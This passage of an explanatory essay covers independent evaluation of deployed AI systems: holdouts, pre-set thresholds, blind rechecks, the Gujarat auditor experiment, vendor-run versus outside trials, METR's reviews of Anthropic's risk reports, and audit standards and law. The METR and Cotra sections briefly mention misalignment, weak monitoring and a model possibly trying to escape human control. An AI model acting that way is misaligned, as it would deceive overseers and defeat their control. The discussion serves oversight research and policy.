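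Stricter reviews might still be correct. To find out, doctors who did not know the client or the date would have to recheck a random sample of approvals and refusals. If the extra refusals before renewals were wrong more often than refusals at other times, EviCore's need to keep its clients would be harming patients.

An experiment could test the motive without access to a company's records. Researchers could give several hundred managers the same cases and the same model, and ask each to choose a threshold. Half would have selected the model themselves and half would have inherited it. Within each half, some managers, chosen at random, would have to report whether the model had paid for itself. A lower threshold among those who had to report would be evidence of justification pressure. A lower threshold among those who had selected the model, whether or not they had to report, would suggest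 self-justification. Researchers could also include a group with a savings goal but no purchase to account for, to measure how far the wish to cut spending lowers the threshold by itself.

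## What independent evaluation can correct

A benefits agency can find out whether a lower threshold does more harm than good without knowing why a manager lowered it, but it needs a measurement the manager cannot influence. An independent evaluation is done by people who did not sell or buy the system, do not run it, and whose pay does not depend on the result. They can use several designs, each of which makes one kind of misleading figure hard to produce.

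### A holdout

Suppose the invented agency reports that its fraud model stopped 140 fraudulent claims in a month, worth £84,000. Staff caught some frauds before the agency bought the model, so they would have found part of that total anyway. To find out how much, the agency can keep a holdout of 1,000 claims, picked at random from each month's 10,000, that staff handle without the model. If staff catch frauds in the holdout at a rate of 80 per 10,000 claims, the model adds only 60 a month, worth £36,000.

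A price cut or a general fall in fraud affects both groups, so it doesn't distort the comparison between them. The enthusiasm of volunteers, which made the Copilot evaluations hard to interpret, doesn't distort it either, because chance decides which cases or people get the system.

Rare outcomes take time to measure. One month's holdout would contain about 8 detected frauds, but the count could easily be 3 or 14 by chance. Over a year the total would be about 96, and chance would usually change it by no more than a fifth.

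Managers may object that a holdout lets frauds through. Here it would let through about six a month, worth £3,600, at an agency that pays £100,000 a month for its licence. The objection is more serious for a hospital alarm that might save lives. A hospital could instead introduce the alarm ward by ward in random order, so that every ward eventually gets it. For patrol software, the police would have to hold out places rather than people, and keep them far enough apart that patrols in one do not affect crime in another.

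### Choices made before launch

Before it sees any results, an agency can write down its threshold, its measure of success and the lowest result that would justify keeping the system. The manager then cannot pick the most flattering of five figures, and nobody can quietly send more cases to review when savings are lower than expected. The document should also state what happens to a flagged claimant.

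In medicine, requiring researchers to register their main outcome in advance may have sharply reduced the share of trials that find a benefit. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined large trials funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit, compared with only 2 of 25 published after 2000, when registration was required. Registration may not explain the whole drop, because other things also changed, including the quality of the ordinary care that new treatments had to beat.

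A threshold fixed in advance may still need to change, because fraudsters adapt and models become less accurate over time. The agency could allow a change only after testing the old and new thresholds on past cases with known answers and publishing the errors each produced.

### Blind rechecks

The agency's records count wrongful refusals as frauds caught. To correct this, an evaluator can draw a random sample of decisions, remove the score and original outcome from each file, and give the files to reviewers who have no stake in the answer. In the month when harsh reviewers raised the measured precision to 46%, accurate blind reviewers would have brought it back to about 28%.

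The number of files depends on how exact the answer must be. For 95% confidence, the sample size is:

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *m*²

Here *p* is the share of flags that are correct and *m* is the margin of error. With *p* = 0.5 and *m* = 0.05, the formula gives 384.2, so the evaluator needs 385 cases.

| Margin of error | Cases needed if half the flags are correct | Cases needed if 28% are correct |
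|---|---|---|
| 10 percentage points | 97 | 78 |
| 5 percentage points | 385 | 310 |
| 3 percentage points | 1,068 | 861 |

A precision of one half requires the largest sample, so an evaluator who can't estimate the precision can safely plan for 385 reviews. At £40 a review, that costs £15,400. The formula assumes a large pool of flags. If the evaluator draws from a single month's 500 flags, about 218 reviews are enough.

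A sample of flagged claims gives no information about the fraud the system missed, so the evaluator must also sample unflagged claims. Missed fraud is much harder to measure, because only 60 of the 9,500 unflagged claims are fraudulent. A sample of 385 would contain two or three fraudulent claims on average, and about 9% of the time it would contain none. If the reviewers found two, the system's recall could be anywhere from about 44% to 96%. To get a useful estimate of recall, an agency needs to review several thousand unflagged claims or sample more heavily from those that scored just below the threshold.

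Blind reviewers will repeat the original staff's mistakes if they work from the same vague rules. The evaluator can have two reviewers judge some of the same files and publish how often they disagree, which at least shows how much of the result is a matter of opinion.

### An end date

Most contracts and programmes continue until someone stops them. If an AI system has an end date, it switches off then unless someone with authority renews it. This should weaken escalation of commitment, because a manager can let the system end by not asking for a renewal, without having to announce a failure.

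An end date tells everyone when the figures need to look good, so it works best with a fixed threshold and an evaluator who chooses at random which months to examine. The date should also be late enough for claimants to finish their appeals. The case for end dates rests mostly on reasoning like this rather than on trials.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

An experiment in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, tested what happens when auditors stop depending on the organisations they audit. The state requires certain factories to have an environmental audit every year. Factories traditionally chose and paid their auditors, so an auditor who reported high pollution readings risked losing a client.

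Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different arrangement. They took 473 plants and randomly chose 233 for new rules:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee.
- Other engineers went back to a random sample of plants and repeated the measurements.
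- In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the repeat measurements earned more.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but the repeat measurements indicated that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the legal limit. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Some auditors worked under both sets of rules in the same year and reported more honestly under the new ones, so the improvement did not come from hiring more honest people.

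The plants' average emissions then fell by 0.21 standard deviations, a modest change compared with the differences between plants. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters. The regulator later adopted random assignment across the state.

All the changes were introduced together, so the experiment cannot show whether random assignment, the central fund or the repeat measurements had the largest effect. It also concerned something a second engineer can remeasure with the same instrument. A benefits agency's closest equivalent to remeasurement is the blind recheck. A finance ministry could copy the other changes by choosing the evaluators of other departments' systems and paying them from a common budget.

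### Developers' trials and outsiders' trials

Researchers have compared studies run by insiders with studies run by outsiders, though in most fields nobody has randomly assigned programmes to one or the other. In criminology, Petrosino and Soydan (2005) analysed 300 randomised trials of programmes meant to stop people reoffending. Trials reported substantially larger effects when the evaluators had also strongly influenced how the programme was designed and run.

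*No effects in independent prevention trials*, by the criminologist Manuel Eisner (2009), sets out two explanations for the larger effects found in trials run by a programme's developers. The "cynical view" is that people with a stake in a programme make choices about design, analysis and reporting that favour it. The "high-fidelity view" is that developers run their own programmes better, so the larger effects are real. Eisner pointed out that the two views lead to different predictions. If careful delivery explains the larger effects, the gap should shrink among trials with equally careful delivery. If bias is the cause, developers' trials should show more signs of it, such as planned outcomes that are missing from the results.

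Sherman and Strang (2009) replied that independent evaluators can also be biased, in the opposite direction. An evaluator may have a reputation for scepticism to protect, and may be slow to conclude that anything works.

A buyer of AI should discount a vendor's trial whichever of Eisner's two views is correct. If the vendor's engineers visited every week during the pilot to adjust the system, its good results may have been real, but the buyer will not get them after the engineers leave.

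The gap between sponsored and independent studies is well documented in medicine. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017), a review of drug and device research, found that studies sponsored by manufacturers were 27% more likely than others to report favourable results and 34% more likely to reach favourable conclusions. Standard checks of study quality did not explain the difference. A sponsor can run a technically sound trial that still favours its product, for instance by comparing a new drug with too low a dose of the old one.

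A hospital AI system shows a similar gap. Epic, an American maker of medical records software, sells a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The company reported an accuracy of 0.76 to 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Wong and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine and found an accuracy of 0.63. At the threshold they examined, the model flagged 18% of stays, only 12% of the flagged stays involved sepsis, and it missed 67% of sepsis cases. Epic objected that hospitals need to tune the model before using it, which is another example of the high-fidelity view. It later overhauled the product. Wong's team was not fully independent, since Michigan Medicine was an Epic customer, but it had no product to sell.

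### METR's reviews of Anthropic

AI labs face an unusual version of the problem because they assess the dangers of models they have spent heavily to build. In August 2026 Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning a model acting on aims its developers did not intend, as low. It had rated the risk very low in February, as reported in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The higher rating is some evidence that the company was not simply choosing the most convenient answer. The *Risk Report* (2026) also includes Claude's review of the assessment, but Claude is Anthropic's own model and therefore far from independent.

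METR, the evaluation group that also measured how AI affects programmers' speed, reviewed that rating in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess agreed with Anthropic's rating, mainly because the models' abilities were still limited. They gave less credit to the company's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there was one. A finding of low risk that depends on limited ability will stop being valid as the models improve.

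The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they were checking the company's argument, not the models. But examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither, and Jurkovic and colleagues say they changed none of their conclusions during the company's review.

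METR has reviewed Anthropic's claims about automated research twice. In the first review, of the February report, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted one missing survey answer as a "no", and said it would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because of other evidence about the model, and Anthropic planned to revise the public text. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

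In all three cases, METR accepted Anthropic's overall conclusion but criticized the support for it. Anthropic may have reached the right conclusions with weak arguments, but an evaluator reluctant to contradict its host might have written similar reviews. Three reviews are too few to tell which explanation is right. The reviews did give the public several criticisms that Anthropic's own reports lacked.

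### Standards for auditors

METR's reviews differed in how much the company let it see and who could edit the result. Several groups have proposed standards for the terms of such reviews. Bodkin and colleagues describe one, the AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1, as a voluntary checklist that outside evaluators can use to show they had a basic level of independence, access and transparency. It covers access to the AI system, data and documents, but does not require access to the underlying code, the development process or the people who did the work.

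Brundage and colleagues (2026) propose four AI Assurance Levels. The lowest, AAL-1, is a short audit of a system and gives limited assurance. From AAL-2 upwards, auditors would have deep access for months, examine how the company manages risk and security, and interview staff about what happens in practice. At AAL-4, they would check continuously, using methods that still work if someone is trying to deceive the auditors. With these levels, readers could tell whether "independently audited" means a week reading some documents or a year inside the company. Even AAL-4 does not test whether staff understand the AI's work, which comprehension audits would do.

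Both proposals are more demanding than ISO/IEC 42001 certification, a common certification for managing AI that Anthropic and OpenAI hold. According to Bodkin and colleagues, its auditors check that management processes exist, but not whether the staff involved understand the work.

Outside audits are about to become more common. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord had no dates until December, when the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, form a team to monitor model safety and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards in place, and they aim to have an independent board committee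 meet to review compliance. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

Each company will hire its own auditor, as the factories in Gujarat did under the old rules. A lenient audit may be riskier for these companies than it was for a dye factory, because they are more prominent. Even so, the accord would be stronger if someone else assigned the auditors.

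### What the law requires of deployers

The European Union's AI Act puts duties on deployers of "high-risk" systems, which include many used to decide on public benefits, support policing or set prices for life and health insurance. Deployers will have to follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to trained people with the authority to intervene, monitor the system and keep its logs. Public bodies and some companies must also assess the effect on people's rights before first using a system. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that overseers can understand the systems' limits, though Bodkin and colleagues observe that it does not specify well how much overseers must understand.

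These duties were to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for the uses above, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. None of the duties requires a deployer to let outsiders measure whether the system is worth having.

In the United States, a memorandum from the White House budget office in April 2025 gave federal agencies until 3 April 2026 to meet minimum standards for "high-impact" AI. Agencies must test such a system before use, write down its expected benefits and costs, monitor it, and give affected people a way to appeal. Someone who did not help develop the system must also review it. That reviewer can work for the agency buying the system, so the review is independent only in a limited sense. An agency must stop using a system that falls short of the standards unless the agency's chief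 AI officer grants a waiver.

No general federal law puts similar duties on private deployers, but some sectors have their own rules. Since January 2026, Medicare Advantage insurers have had to answer standard prior authorization requests within seven days and give a specific reason for each denial. They must also publish their approval, denial and appeal rates each year, and the first figures were due on 31 March 2026. The insurers can combine all types of care in these figures, which would have hidden the rise in UnitedHealthcare's denials for skilled nursing facilities.

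American bank regulators have long expected banks to document their models, log any problems and fix them. Bodkin and colleagues point out that the regulators' 2026 guidance leaves out generative AI and agents because they are new and changing quickly.

### Access, money and authority

An evaluator who sees only what the company selects can check only part of the company's account. Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that six METR researchers have had Anthropic laptops, office space and access to internal tools since October. Anthropic gave up its veto but can still require redactions in set categories, such as customer data or details of model design. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

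Giving evaluators better access does not let readers see the same evidence. METR says that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted from the November assessment of Anthropic's research speed could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and that researchers at both organizations were unsure how to interpret it. Outsiders therefore cannot check the very points on which another expert might have disagreed.

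A second difficulty is how evaluators are paid. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires evaluators to be independent and says they should not hold equity in the company they assess. METR takes no cash from AI labs but accepts free tokens for research, which *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues are worth a great deal of money. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that labs pay into a common fund, because donations are unpredictable and too small. This resembles Gujarat's central fund, but would protect evaluators less if each lab could still choose its own evaluator.

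Gyges raises other objections in a fierce essay that answers the question in its title with "No". METR has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some lab staff. An accountant with such ties might have to step aside. But few people know enough to assess these models, and many of them have worked or studied with people at the labs. An evaluator can also have a reason to be too harsh, since an organisation that looks for dangers attracts attention by finding them.

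Governments have incentives too. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the EU, presents third-party evaluation as a way to support trust and "confident adoption" of AI. An evaluator funded for that purpose might find it awkward to advise against adoption.

For the most advanced models, even a well-paid evaluator with full access may lack a reliable test. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that people are discussing audits that the science cannot yet support. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control, and companies do not make standard claims that an auditor could confirm or refute. Cotra therefore wants companies to publish more of the evidence itself. This objection is much weaker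 for a fraud model or a police alert, because an evaluator can often find out what happened.

Most evaluators can only advise. Anthropic can end METR's access, as Gyges stresses. Consultants hired by an Australian department never finished a critical report on Robodebt, though the department paid for it. British police chiefs raised the threshold on the Police National Database after a sound finding of bias, then reversed the change within weeks because forces objected to losing leads.

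More checking does not necessarily help if no one acts on the results. In a later experiment in Gujarat, the same four economists arranged for some plants to get about twice as many government inspections, but average emissions barely changed. Their explanation was that the regulator had already been aiming its own inspections at the extreme polluters, the plants it was prepared to punish.

### After a good evaluation

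Suppose a sound independent evaluation establishes that the benefits agency's model has a precision of 28%. The agency still has to decide how much weight to give the harm of wrongly refusing a claimant. If refusing an honest person does three times as much harm as stopping a fraud does good, refusing everyone the model flags clearly does more harm than good (0.28 × 1 − 0.72 × 3 = −1.88 per case). If the agency sets the harm at 0.3 times that good, the same policy yields a small gain (0.28 × 1 − 0.72 × 0.3 = +0.06). A manager under pressure to justify the system can therefore accept every number in the evaluation and argue for a lower weight instead, and sampling case files can't settle what the weight should be.

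Deployers also choose which systems to evaluate. An organisation with ten systems can commission a rigorous study of the one it expects to do well and leave the other nine alone. It may also withhold a bad result. Listing each evaluation in a public register when work begins, as medical researchers do with trials, would expose missing results but not the systems nobody examined.

Evaluation results also go out of date quickly. The vendor may update the model a month after the evaluation, or the agency may change the threshold, and managers can go on citing a precision figure that no longer applies. They can also quote a careful finding without its qualifications, as happened with the figure of 26 minutes saved a day from the Copilot evaluations.

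The evaluation will usually compare the system with the way staff worked before. It won't show whether the agency would have done better to spend £1.2m a year on more caseworkers or clearer application forms, unless somebody tests those too.

Some of the people a system affects never appear in its records. EviCore's "sentinel effect" includes doctors who stopped asking for scans, and a benefits agency with a harsh reputation may deter people who are entitled to help from applying. A holdout picked from submitted claims leaves these people out. To measure the effect, the agency would have to introduce the system in randomly chosen areas and compare how many people apply there and elsewhere.
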